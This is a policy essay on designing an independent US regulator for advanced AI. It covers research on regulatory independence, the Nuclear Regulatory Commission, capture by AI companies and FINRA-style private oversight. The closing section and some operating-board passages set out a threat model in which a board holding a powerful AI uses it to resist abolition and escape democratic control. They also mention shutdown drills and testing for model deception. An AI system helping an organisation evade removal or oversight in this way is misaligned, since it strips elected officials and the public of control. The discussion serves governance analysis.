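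The result is also somewhat fragile. The correlation between legal and practical independence is close to zero (0.03) without adjustment for differences between countries. The result also falls just short of even a lenient test of statistical significance if a departure counts as political up to nine or twelve months after a change of government, instead of six.

The correlation is probably near zero because of which countries write the strongest statutes. Italy's regulators score high on Gilardi's index and Germany's score low. If governments with a weaker reputation for obeying the law compensate by promising more independence on paper, strong statutes will often appear where they are least effective. Comparing countries with a similar respect for law then shows an effect that isn't visible in the raw figures.

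The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Maggetti asked whether legal protection guarantees independence, and a few exceptions are enough to show that it doesn't. Hanretty and Koop asked whether it helps on average, and Maggetti's sixteen agencies are too few to detect a modest average effect reliably. The studies also measure different things, since the head of a regulator may keep the job for ten years while taking a minister's calls every week.

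Together, these findings suggest that Congress could make an AGI board somewhat more independent by protecting it in law, but that the surrounding politics would matter more. The finding about the rule of law may not apply in the United States. Respect for the law helps a regulator in Western Europe because the law protects it, but after *Slaughter*, a US president could probably take control of the board while obeying every court.

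### Independent of which politicians?

A government that cannot dismiss regulators has more reason to choose loyal ones. Ennser-Jedenastik (2016), in *The Politicization of Regulatory Agencies*, studied about 700 senior appointments at more than 100 agencies in 16 Western European countries between 1996 and 2013. The more legal independence an agency had, the more likely its new leaders were to have ties to a governing party. He suggests that politicians who can no longer give a regulator orders try to appoint someone who will act as they want without being told.

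Thatcher's *Regulation after delegation*, by contrast, reports that European regulators were well insulated from party politics. Both accounts may be right, because partisan appointments could be fairly rare overall and still be more common at the agencies with the strongest protection. A party tie also doesn't prove that an appointee is obedient or incompetent, and some appointees become more attached to the agency than to the party that chose them.

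For the licensing board, the worry raised by the finding outweighs the reassurance from the average effect of legal independence. Suppose a two-term president fills four of the seven seats with party loyalists, and the other party then wins the White House. Nobody leaves early, and the four outvote their colleagues on every important licence. The board would look extremely independent if measured by departures. It would indeed be independent of the White House, but voters would be living under the policy of the party they had just rejected. The democratic objection is strongest in this case, because the legal protection works as written and keeps a former president's appointees in power.

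### What the measures would miss on an AGI board

Most of these measures concern independence from politicians. Gilardi and Maggetti note that a regulator must also be independent of the companies it regulates, and they suggest checking how often staff move between the two and whether the agency has enough money and people. They did not find that industry had systematically captured the agencies they studied. But independence from both does not guarantee good regulation. Britain's Financial Services Authority, which they describe as independent in law and in practice, was still blamed for light-touch supervision before the financial crisis.

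An AGI board could depend on companies in ways that the usual questions about budgets, presidential interference and resignations would not reveal. Suppose its testers can reach a new model only through the developer's computers, and the developer decides when they get access and which version they see. The developer could then shape the result by granting access only a week before the board's decision is due. An observer would learn more by asking how many tests the board runs on its own equipment, how often its findings contradict the developer's, and how many of its engineers expect their next job to be at a company they now inspect.

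The operating board would have the same terms of office, appointment rules and funding as the licensing board, so it would also score 0.86 on Gilardi's index, even though it controlled the most capable AI system in existence. The index has a question about regulatory powers but none about what a body could do without legal authority. Turnover figures would not show this either, since they would look the same whether members stayed for years because politicians respected the law or because politicians feared what the system could do to them.

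To judge the operating board's independence, observers would need to know what the government could still do without the board's cooperation. Congress could require regular drills in which engineers from outside the board take over the system or shut it down. A failed drill would show that elected officials had already lost control, but a successful one would prove less, because a board that cooperates in a drill might not cooperate when its survival is at stake.

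## What does the Nuclear Regulatory Commission show?

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), an expert board that licenses a dangerous technology, is the American agency most like an AGI licensing board. Since 1975 it has decided who may build and run civilian reactors, and for most of that time the law barred presidents from dismissing its members over policy. Nuclear physics, like AI, has both civilian and military uses. An AI model that helps a hospital find flaws in its own software can also help an army find flaws in an enemy's.

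### When the overseers want what the agency wants

The NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), both promoted nuclear power and regulated it. In October 1945, President Truman's administration backed a War Department bill that would have kept atomic energy close to the military. Some senators feared this would suggest that atomic energy was only for weapons. In 1946 Congress instead created the AEC as a civilian agency, with five members whom the president could remove only for cause. The AEC made the country's nuclear weapons, and from 1954 it also licensed private reactors.

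The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, made up of nine senators and nine representatives, oversaw the AEC. The Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations* describes it as one of the most powerful committees in the history of Congress. Every bill on atomic energy went to the committee. The AEC had to keep it "fully and currently informed", and the committee could see restricted data that other committees could not. Senator Stuart Symington had served on the Armed Services Committee for eighteen years without learning how many atomic weapons the military had or where it kept them. He found out after he joined the joint committee in 1971.

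The committee used its power when President Eisenhower nominated John McCone to the AEC in 1958, agreeing to confirm him only after he assured it that he shared its view of how to run the agency. McCone later sided with the committee even against Eisenhower's budget policies. Chief Justice Roberts's claim that insulating an agency from the president makes it depend on Congress fits the AEC very well.

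But the committee's members wanted more nuclear power and pushed the AEC to build faster. The scholars Harold Green and Alan Rosenthal, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, describe the committee urging a "willing but cautious" AEC to expand its programmes. The committee also defended the agency against other members of Congress, few of whom knew much about the subject. According to the NRC's own history, a growing number of critics in the 1960s complained that the AEC's rules on radiation and reactor safety were too lax.

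By 1974 supporters and critics of nuclear power agreed that promotion and regulation belonged in separate agencies. Chet Holifield, who sponsored the bill to separate them, was himself a former chairman of the joint committee. President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on 11 October 1974, and the NRC opened on 19 January 1975 (Wellock and Boyle, 2025, *Atomic Fission*). The AEC's other work, including weapons, went to an agency that soon became part of the Department of Energy. In 1976 the campaign group Common Cause called the joint committee a "huckster for the nuclear power industry", and Congress abolished it the next year.

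So legislative oversight can be captured too, even if no legislator takes a bribe. Neither the voters nor most of Congress could see the information they needed to judge the risks. This weakens the defense that the joint committee was democratic because voters had elected its members and many of them shared the members' enthusiasm. A small group of legislators with sole access to an AGI board's secret files could be captured in the same way. Congress could instead give access to two committees with different interests, such as commerce and public health, although the board would then face conflicting demands.

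### How the commission works

The NRC has always been less insulated than the licensing board would be, even when its members had protection from dismissal.

| | NRC | Licensing board |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Five | Seven |
| Length of term | Five years | Fourteen years |
| Seats opening | One a year | One every two years |
| When a new president's appointees form a majority | Third year | Seventh or eighth year |
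| Chair | Chosen by the president from the members | Chosen by the members |
| Money | Mostly industry fees, but Congress approves the spending every year | Its own source |

A new president could therefore change the NRC's direction within one term just by filling vacancies. Its record is weak evidence of how a board would behave if it could outlast two presidencies.

People who object to a reactor can ask the NRC for a hearing before it issues the licence. They have to raise a specific problem, such as an outdated estimate of flooding, and show that it deserves a hearing. A panel, usually a lawyer and two technical experts, then decides who is right. The losing side can appeal to the commissioners and then to a court. This lets outsiders argue that the regulator is being careless, which would be hard to do in court alone. But the NRC decides whom to admit, and under *NRC v. Texas*, people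 it keeps out may be unable to sue later.

The commissioners also testify to committees in both houses. The NRC's *Status Report on the Licensing Activities and Regulatory Duties* (2026) covers how often the agency meets its licensing deadlines, how many hours it spends on inspections and how many staff it has. The NRC also answers to an inspector general and to Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). This oversight doesn't always lead to change. In May 2025 GAO gave the NRC nine priority recommendations, on subjects including the security of radioactive material. More than a year later the NRC had carried out none of them, according to GAO (2026).

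### Too lenient and too cautious

The best-known evidence that the NRC was too close to industry comes from the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In the autumn of 2001, NRC staff suspected cracks in tubes that pass through the reactor's lid and drafted an order to shut the plant down by the end of the year. The owner wanted more time, and the NRC let the plant run until mid-February. Workers then discovered that leaking acid had eaten a hole the size of a football in the steel lid, leaving about a centimetre of lining to hold back the reactor's pressure. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had waited largely to spare the owner the cost of an early shutdown.

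Other critics think the NRC was so cautious that it stopped companies from building reactors. According to the American Action Forum, a think tank quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Overhauls Licensing Framework* (2026), the NRC had approved only two nuclear plants under the licensing framework it adopted in 1989. That figure is too low, because the NRC also licensed projects that utilities never built, such as Fermi 3 in Michigan and two more reactors at Turkey Point in Florida.

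The reactors that did go ahead suggest that licensing was only part of the problem. The NRC took nearly four years to license Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia, but the first of them took more than eleven more years to enter service, and the project cost over twice its original estimate. In South Carolina, utilities abandoned two half-built reactors of the same design in 2017, five years after the NRC licensed them. Cheap natural gas also made new reactors less attractive. Still, strict rules can raise construction costs as well as delay a licence, so these cases don't show that the NRC was blameless.

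The two complaints are compatible. Closing a working plant immediately hurts a company whose managers the commission's staff deal with every week. Delaying a new design mostly hurts future customers, who don't know what they are missing, while approving a bad one could end a regulator's career. An AGI board might likewise tolerate faults in a model that millions already use but demand years of evidence from a newcomer.

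### Congress changes the goal, then the president takes control

By 2024 most of Congress thought the NRC was too slow. The ADVANCE Act, which only two senators opposed, required it to rewrite its mission statement so that licensing would be efficient and would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear power. The law also cut fees for advanced reactors and newly allowed the agency to hire people directly, pay them more and award bonuses.

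Defenders of an AGI board can cite this law as evidence that elected legislators can redirect an insulated agency without dismissing anyone. Opponents can cite GAO's *Nuclear Power*, which reports that by July 2026 the NRC had paid $335,000 in bonuses to 18 people under the new powers but had not used two of those powers.

President Trump moved much faster. Executive Order 14300, which he signed on 23 May 2025, told the NRC to propose new rules within nine months and finish them within eighteen, according to Mondaq's *Ordering The Reform Of The Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. The rules were to include quicker approvals and revised radiation limits. Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* says the order directs the NRC to refocus on encouraging new nuclear power, a job Congress had tried to take away from the regulator in 1974.

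Three weeks after signing the order, Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democrat who had chaired the NRC under President Biden. The statute still required cause, and Hanson said that Trump had given none. The Supreme Court did not decide *Trump v. Slaughter* until a year later, so the president had gained much of his control over the NRC before the Court ruled that he was entitled to it.

The ruling makes that control harder to challenge. Justice Sotomayor's dissent lists the NRC among the agencies whose protection is now in doubt, according to National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey’s Executor* (2026). *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies* (Clark, Cheuk and Farah, 2026) reports that critics quickly warned that presidents could use the decision against the NRC. Within days, a White House official cited *Slaughter* to justify firing members of the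 Election Assistance Commission, in a statement to Scripps News (*Trump removes remaining members of the federal Election Assistance Commission*).

In June 2026, shortly before the ruling, the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, defended its autonomy. He said that "independence does not mean isolation" and that rising demand for power required faster licensing (Acharya, 2026, *‘Independence does not mean isolation’*). Nieh may sincerely believe this, and the ADVANCE Act supports him. But once commissioners can lose their jobs for disagreeing with the president, outsiders have more trouble telling whether they mean what they say or are just obeying him. Commissioners also now take a bigger risk if they complain publicly, as Bradley Crowell did in May. He told senators that the agency had lost 510 employees in sixteen months and gained only 59, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Nuclear Regulators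 Show Concern Over Staffing Impacts on Work* (2026).

### What the new rules do

In October 2026 the NRC finished its first major change to reactor rules under the order. Companies applying for a commercial licence may now reuse test data from reactor projects run by the Energy and Defense departments. Supporters told the NRC that the traditional route was slow and expensive. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that opponents, including the Union of Concerned Scientists, feared that the military's tolerance for risk might differ and that secrecy could keep some data from civilian reviewers. The NRC replied that it would still review every application independently. Reusing good data is sensible, but it makes the regulator rely more on a department that promotes nuclear power.

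A second rule sets deadlines for contested hearings, many of which used to take years. The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026) reports limits of eighteen, twelve or six months, depending on how complex the case is. Hearings will also start soon after the NRC admits an objection, rather than after its staff finish their technical review. Challengers will get an answer sooner but may have to argue before they have seen the staff's conclusions. National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) reports that the NRC responded to some criticism by dropping plans to limit representation by people who aren't lawyers and to make challengers argue the merits before it had admitted their objections.

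A third rule, published on 17 November, would narrow the work of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of outside experts that has reviewed reactor safety since the 1950s. The committee would concentrate on "novel or noteworthy" safety issues. It would stop reviewing the NRC's safety research every three years and lose its right to recommend a new rule and get a reply within 90 days. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) reports that the rule takes effect in February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections by 17 December. The committee's chairman supports the rule. But the committee's experts are among the few outsiders who can both understand the NRC's work and criticise it in public.

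### Is the commission faster, and is it less safe?

The clearest example of faster licensing is the first BWRX-300, a small reactor whose construction the NRC approved in 14 months. Freedom Bunker's *The NRC Lost A Sixth Of Its Staff* (2026), an opinion article that defends the recent changes, compares this with an earlier estimate of 36 months and with the nearly four years for Vogtle. The comparison with Vogtle is misleading because Vogtle's licence covered both building and running the reactors, while the BWRX-300's owner still needs permission to operate it. We also can't tell from one quick approval whether the order, the new law or a better application saved the time.

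The NRC did this with fewer people. Its staff fell from 2,957 in July 2024 to 2,477 in June 2026. The NRC dismissed only four of those who left, and nine in ten retired or resigned, according to GAO figures that Freedom Bunker cites. Crowell complained that the agency had lost its most experienced people and would replace them with "interns and fellows". But most of the officials and outsiders GAO interviewed were not worried about safety or delays, though some of them worked for the NRC and had reason to sound confident.

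GAO thought it was too soon to assess whether simpler procedures had made up for the lost staff. As of early December 2026, there is no good measure of how the changes have affected safety. A few years without a serious accident would prove little, as would be true of an AGI board. Researchers could learn more by checking how often reviewers demand changes to a design, and whether inspectors report fewer faults at plants whose condition has not improved.

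### How far does the comparison with AI go?

Some of the NRC's methods would suit the AGI licensing board. The NRC stations inspectors at every operating nuclear plant and rotates them so that they don't grow too close to the people they watch. The board could do the same at the largest AI companies, where inspectors could see a training run in progress instead of waiting for the developer's account.

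Nuclear and AI technology are less alike. The United States has fewer than a hundred working power reactors, and engineers can estimate much of the risk by studying the parts. If a pump fails once in 100 attempts to start it, and its backup is equally reliable, the chance of both failing is 1 in 10,000, provided that no single event disables both. At Fukushima in 2011, one tsunami knocked out most of the backup generators. Still, engineers know what a pump is supposed to do and can test it thousands of times. Nobody can divide an AI model into parts with known failure rates and calculate the chance that it will deceive its operators.

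Reactor designs also change slowly, so the NRC can spend years reviewing an application for a forty-year licence. A company might replace a frontier model before even the shortest of the new hearings ended. The NRC can also close a reactor for good, but a stolen copy of a model can still run on somebody else's computers after the board withdraws the model's licence.

The government also began with far more expertise in nuclear power than it has in AI. It built the first reactors, and its national laboratories still employ people who can check a company's claims. The leading AI systems were built by private companies, which know the most about them. An AGI board would have to recruit from those companies or train its own specialists. The NRC has trouble keeping staff even with the government's long experience in nuclear power.

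The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) is a closer comparison for the operating board than the NRC, which has never controlled a nuclear weapon. The AEC made weapons, but under the law Congress passed in 1946, it could build only as many as the president approved, and that approval had to be renewed at least once a year. The president could also order the AEC to hand weapons over to the armed forces.

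## Would the AI companies come to control their regulator?

Unlike the early nuclear regulators, a licensing board would depend on the companies it licensed for much of its knowledge. Critics of an insulated board fear regulatory capture, in which an industry steers its regulator away from the public interest and toward its own. If the law also stopped elected officials from dismissing the board's members, voters would have little hope of regaining control of it.

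### How an industry wins over its regulator

The economist George Stigler described capture as an exchange of favours in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). An industry wants things only a government can provide, such as subsidies, fixed prices or rules that keep out new competitors, and politicians want votes and campaign money. The public tends to lose because each person's share of the cost is small. If a rule earns three companies $100 million each and costs 100 million households $5 each, the households lose $200 million more than the companies gain. But each company would still profit after spending millions to get the rule, while few people would spend an afternoon opposing it to save $5.

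A board captured by the large AI companies could still set strict rules, because strict rules can shield those companies from smaller competitors. A safety test that costs $50 million per model would be a minor expense for a company that spends billions on training, but it could put a start-up out of business.

An industry can also win over a regulator without trading anything. If the board's staff cannot test a model themselves, they have to ask its maker, who can choose what to mention. Regulators who spend their days with clever engineers may come to share their views, which the legal scholar James Kwak calls cultural capture. A tester who hopes to work for a company has a reason not to offend it. Commissioners with fourteen-year terms don't need campaign money, but they still need someone to explain the test results, and protecting them from dismissal does not remove any of these influences.

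### Showing capture instead of asserting it

It is tempting to call any decision that pleases an industry capture. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), reserve the word for a repeated pattern that the industry brings about on purpose. On their test, somebody who alleges capture has to show three things:

1. what the public interest required, stated clearly enough that evidence could prove the claim wrong;
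2. that policy moved away from it and toward what the industry wanted;
3. that the industry meant this to happen and did something that could plausibly have caused it.

The licensing board could drop a safety test that the companies disliked without having been captured by them. If independent researchers had already found the test useless, dropping it didn't harm the public, however hard the companies lobbied. If the test was good but the board dropped it because it had run out of staff, the companies didn't cause the decision. A single bad decision isn't enough to establish capture either, so the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's delay in closing the Davis-Besse plant doesn't prove that the industry controlled it.

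Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than if there were no regulation, from weak capture, which makes regulation less useful but not worthless. An AGI board that let the companies soften a few tests might still stop the most dangerous models, which would be a reason to repair the board rather than abolish it.

The best-known study of capture in AI policy, *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024) by Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell, Nick Gabrieli and Chinmay Deshpande, draws on interviews with 17 experts on American AI policy. Fifteen said companies influenced which issues policymakers discussed, and thirteen mentioned direct advocacy. Ten pointed to companies' influence over academics, nine to their control of information, seven to their high status, and seven to their influence on the media. Most worried that capture would lead to weak rules,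 no rules, or rules that favoured some goals at the expense of others.

The opinions of seventeen experts cannot establish how common capture is, and the number who mention a channel doesn't measure how well it works. The United States also had no dedicated AI regulator to capture. The study is best read as a 2024 list of places to look for capture.

### Phone calls and campaign money

More direct evidence comes from May 2026, when President Trump cancelled the signing of an executive order on AI on the day of the ceremony, after one phone call from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised him on technology. *Meta扎克伯格曾私下致电特朗普*, an article by 张 on a Chinese financial news site, attributes this account to Politico.

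In August, Trump spoke to Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, who opposed a plan for a national AI regulator. Zuckerberg urged Trump to appoint people who shared the president's preference for light regulation, but did not ask him to drop the plan, according to a person briefed on the call who was cited in Mint's *Mark Zuckerberg voice concern over proposed FINRA-style AI watchdog in private call*. Companies could make the same request about the licensing board, and if they could help choose its members, they would not need to have anyone dismissed.

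Constantin (2026), in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run*, sees a pattern of binding reviews of AI models becoming voluntary after the industry contacts the White House. These events meet part of Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, because companies objected and policy then moved their way. But Trump already disliked regulation, so it is hard to know how much the executives' calls mattered. People also disagree about what the public interest required. Zuckerberg has argued that delaying a model by even a month would endanger America's lead over China, and anyone who agrees with him will think the change served the public well. The calls show that a few executives have remarkable access to the president, but they don't prove capture.

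The industry also spends heavily on elections, though not all on one side. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Leading the Future, a group that wants light federal rules and is backed by the investor Marc Andreessen, spent at least $54 million on the 2026 midterms. Public First, which wants stricter rules and gets some of its money from Anthropic, spent more than $63 million. They fought hardest over Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law and ran for Congress. Public First spent $15 million to help him and Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, and he lost the primary.

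Leading the Future backed 48 candidates, of whom 41 won, compared with 10 out of 17 for Public First. These results are a poor measure of the money's influence, because Leading the Future supported many candidates in safe seats. Some of the candidates it backed also turned out to support regulation.

Stigler's account is harder to apply to an industry divided like this. But companies that want to stop a regulator from being created have the easier task. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. According to Lau and colleagues, Democrats will hold 56 seats in the new Congress, so even if all of them supported a licensing board, 41 opponents could block it.

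A company that supports regulation may also want to write it. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had privately shown to members of Congress. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. Even then, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington. Hashim's *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026) argues that this might make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today.

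Anthropic promised to rewrite parts of the draft. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a law that would let the government block models that failed independent safety tests, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. The episode illustrates the influence over the agenda that 15 of Wei's 17 experts described. It isn't evidence of capture, because no policy has changed and public criticism seems to have influenced the company.

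### Who is able to check a model?

Lobbying would matter less if the board could check for itself whether a company was telling the truth, but few people outside the companies can do that now. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, observe that the expertise needed to test frontier models has increasingly moved into private firms. Outside evaluators can test a model only with its maker's consent and under a non-disclosure agreement, and they need permission again for each release. An evaluator who embarrasses a company may therefore lose access to its next model.

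Pay is a large part of the difficulty. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, estimates that a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year, while the ordinary federal pay scale stops below $200,000. A board with its own funding could afford to compete. Hiring 200 engineers at that rate would cost $200 million a year. Five developers that only just met the Frontier Act's size threshold would together spend nearly $17 billion a year on AI, so a fee of about 1.2% of that spending would cover the engineers' pay. The main obstacle is that Congress, as Thomas points out, doesn't let civil servants earn $1 million.

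Higher pay would make the board less dependent on companies for information, but many of its engineers would still come from those companies and have friends working there. The law could require them to sell their shares, but it could not undo their earlier belief that a fast release was a good idea.

Amodei has proposed placing evaluators inside companies with "employee-like access", which would let them see problems that a company might leave out of a report. But they would work every day beside the people they were supposed to check, so the board would need to rotate them, as the nuclear regulator does with its resident inspectors.

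### A regulator that the industry pays for

Several people have suggested that the industry should do much of the regulating itself, under government supervision. Their model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit corporation that oversees American stockbrokers. Brokers must join and pay fees, and FINRA writes rules for them, examines their records and punishes violations. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, must approve FINRA's rules, and a member who loses a case can appeal to the SEC and then to a court. Thomas reports that FINRA's board has twelve public governors and ten from the industry.

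On 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for frontier AI. Companies would submit models up to thirty days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and deception. Taking part would be voluntary at first and later become a condition of releasing a model in the United States. The companies would pay for the body, the federal government would oversee it, and a board of independent technical experts would review the models.

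Three days later Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop. The new regulator would report to the SEC, and Wall Street and Silicon Valley would help set the safety standards. The report, carried by Claims Journal as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*, notes that nobody had yet explained who would fund the regulator or what the SEC would do.

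In its own blueprint, published in June, OpenAI favoured building on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing office in the Commerce Department. Thomas would combine the two ideas by having a private body write the rules and an expanded CAISI supervise it.

FINRA is an awkward model for an AI regulator. It mostly supervises the firms that sell investments and seldom vets a particular investment before it goes on sale, whereas Hassabis wants roughly that kind of vetting for AI models. It also enforces federal securities laws that Congress has built up over nearly a century, and AI has no comparable body of law. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) cites the campaign group Better Markets, which found little evidence that FINRA polices brokers adequately even with the SEC's backing.

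Thomas tries to prevent capture through the regulator's design. Independent governors would outnumber industry ones, and the supervisor could write a rule itself if the private body failed to act. But each independent governor would need the support of a majority of the industry governors, because Thomas wants the independent governors to command respect across the industry. If the industry held ten seats, as at FINRA, five industry governors could block any candidate they thought too strict. The independent majority might then consist of people the companies had approved.

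### Does *Slaughter* strengthen the case for private oversight?

Since *Trump v. Slaughter* probably rules out an insulated federal licensing board, some people who want insulation now look for it outside government. Wilf-Townsend (2026) argues in *How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation* that the events of 2026 make that option more attractive. In February the secretary of defense declared Anthropic a supply chain risk after it refused certain contract terms, and a federal court blocked the move. In June the commerce secretary ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models. Anthropic had to switch the models off for everyone, and said the order did not explain the security concern in detail.

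The order may have been justified, but outsiders had no good way to tell. Wilf-Townsend thinks private auditors could have given the public an expert opinion independent of both the government and the company. The president could not dismiss the auditors by letter, and their contracts could outlast an administration. Wilf-Townsend also worries about favouritism, since a government that can punish one AI company can reward its rival. Stigler's exchange of favours applies to a single firm as well as to a whole industry.

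In *SCOTUS killed the independent agency. AI governance doesn't need one*, Andrew Freedman proposes separating the measurement of AI systems from decisions about what to do with them. Accredited private organisations would do the measuring and report to CAISI, while elected and accountable institutions would keep every power to punish or forbid. Freedman has a stake in the argument because he leads Fathom, a non-profit that promotes private verification. He adds that the independence of federal agencies was always partly an illusion. That goes a little too far, since Hanretty and Koop found that legal protection made regulators in Western Europe modestly more independent.

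The Washington Legal Foundation, a conservative legal group, objects that a private regulator modelled on FINRA would be unconstitutional. Morgan (2026), in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, points out that the Constitution sets out how the government must appoint officers who exercise executive power. FINRA enforces federal law, but nobody appointed its officials that way. If courts accepted this argument, both FINRA and any AI version of it would be unconstitutional.

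Even without such a ruling, the law limits how independent a private regulator can be. Thomas explains that a private body's rules cannot bind anyone until a government agency approves them, and that some courts also want the agency to be able to edit them. After *Slaughter*, the president can control that agency, so a president who wanted weaker rules could have it reject strong ones. The more Congress shielded the private body from the agency, the more likely a court would be to strike the arrangement down.

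Freedman's verifiers would be easier to defend legally because they would not give orders to anyone. He hopes that competition will reward the verifiers that find the most risks, but a company that can choose its own verifier has a reason to pick one that finds few. The same problem arose with credit-rating agencies in the 2008 financial crisis, because the firms whose bonds they rated paid their fees.

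The democratic objection would also apply more strongly to a private regulator. An elected president and Senate would at least choose the licensing board's members. FINRA's member firms fund it and fill some of its board seats, while voters can influence it only through the SEC.

None of these federal plans had become law by early December 2026. In September the White House was choosing between a FINRA-style body and voluntary ratings like Hollywood's film ratings, either of which the industry would have run. A month later Bessent called on the companies to police themselves, according to The Straits Times' *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton, to report*. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026) reports that Clayton's task force is considering a requirement to report incidents, which is much weaker than a licensing requirement. On 2 December Ramzanali and Lenhart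 still listed the FINRA model among several ideas in circulation. The states have gone further. In July Illinois became the first to require yearly independent audits of frontier developers, and Connecticut is setting up a pilot programme for private verifiers.

### Does insulation make capture more or less likely?

Insulation would stop companies from using the president to control the board's decisions. If Trump had been unable to dismiss commissioners, phoning him would have helped the companies less, and they would have had to persuade a majority of the board.

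If commissioners decide independently, a company would find a majority of seven harder to win over than a single official only when its chance with each is below 50%. With a 30% chance of persuading any particular official, the company has a 30% chance of getting its way if one cabinet secretary decides, but only about a 13% chance if it needs four of seven commissioners. If its chance with each official is 60%, its chance with the board is about 71%, so the public would be better protected by the single secretary. If all seven commissioners came from the same few companies, they would be less independent. An argument that convinced one would probably convince the others, and having seven of them would offer little extra protection.

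Insulation helps most when the board's members are hard to influence and different from one another. That depends on who is appointed, and the president would still choose the nominees. If Congress created the board in 2027, Trump would nominate all seven original members, and with staggered terms the last of them could serve until 2041. The Senate's new Democratic majority might reject nominees who were too close to the industry, but it could also confirm people with impressive credentials whose sympathies it misjudged.

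Capture by the AI companies would be hard to correct. A president elected to be tougher on the companies could replace a captured secretary at once but would have to wait years for a majority on a captured board. For-cause removal would help only if a member had broken a rule, because honestly agreeing with the companies is not misconduct.

Insulating the regulator from elected officials would also remove a political pressure on the industry. NDTV Profit cites an exit poll in which two-thirds of voters said that AI would do society more harm than good. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects members of Congress to fear those voters more than the industry's money. Commissioners would have no such fear, since they would spend their time with the companies and rarely have to face the public.

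An insulated board would be safer from lobbying at the White House, but more vulnerable to slower influences such as shared habits of thought and the hope of a better job. I expect it would resist capture better than a cabinet secretary only if it had its own experts and its own access to the models. Without those, long terms would mostly make any capture last longer.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

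The best evidence comes from an experiment by Esther Duflo and colleagues, which Wilf-Townsend describes. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors systematically underreported it. For other factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them fixed fees from a common pool and checked their work more closely. These auditors reported more accurately, and those factories polluted less.

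The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the result depended on the money. Pollution is also easier to measure than an AI model's willingness to deceive people, so dishonest pollution auditors are easier to catch. But the result suggests that industry fees need not be harmful if no company can decide who inspects it or how much the inspector earns. Congress could set the licensing board's fees by law and assign testers by lottery. Nguyen and colleagues would apply a stricter rule to the standards, with no industry money going to the people who define what "safe" means.

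The board could hire its own experts to depend less on the companies' information, but expertise alone has done little in the past to stop regulators who share an industry's enthusiasm from being too lenient. The Atomic Energy Commission had some of the best nuclear scientists in the world, and critics still found its safety rules too lax. The board would need experts whose careers did not depend on AI growing quickly, and few such experts exist.

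The evidence for cooling-off periods, which stop officials from joining a regulated company for a year or two after they leave, is mixed. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann, 2018) found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (Ed deHaan and colleagues, 2015) found that the prospect of private work was generally associated with tougher enforcement by SEC lawyers, perhaps because they wanted to show their skill. An AI tester might similarly build a reputation by finding flaws that others had missed.

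A ban would also make recruiting harder. An engineer who could earn $1 million a year at an AI company would give up $2 million by waiting two years. The board could pay people during the ban, or bar each person only from companies whose models they had tested. But there are so few frontier developers that an experienced tester might have worked on models from all of them.

Congress could also create a public advocate, an office with its own staff and lawyers that argues for the public before the regulator. Many American states have one for electricity customers. Adam Fremeth, Guy Holburn and Pablo Spiller found in *The Impact of Consumer Advocates on Regulatory Policy in the Electric Utility Sector* (2014) that regulators in those states tended to allow power companies lower profits. States that created advocates may already have been tougher on power companies, so the advocates may not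 explain the whole difference.

An advocate for AI safety would have a harder job than one who argues about electricity prices, and would need the right to read confidential test results. But the advocate could challenge the board for being too lenient, which a company that had just received a licence would not do.

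## Could the board itself become a power that no one can remove?

Courts, public advocates and new laws can correct a captured board only if the board obeys them. American agencies nearly always do. Some critics of insulation fear that an AGI authority would be the exception, for these reasons:

1. Congress can abolish an agency by passing a law, but the law has no effect until people carry it out.
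2. An ordinary agency complies because it depends on others. Someone else holds its money and commands the police, and its staff would stop working for bosses who had lost their legal authority.
3. The operating board would hold an AI system that could do the staff's work, earn money, gather intelligence on opponents, persuade the public and defend its own computers.
4. So the board could ignore a law that abolished it, and nobody might be able to enforce that law.

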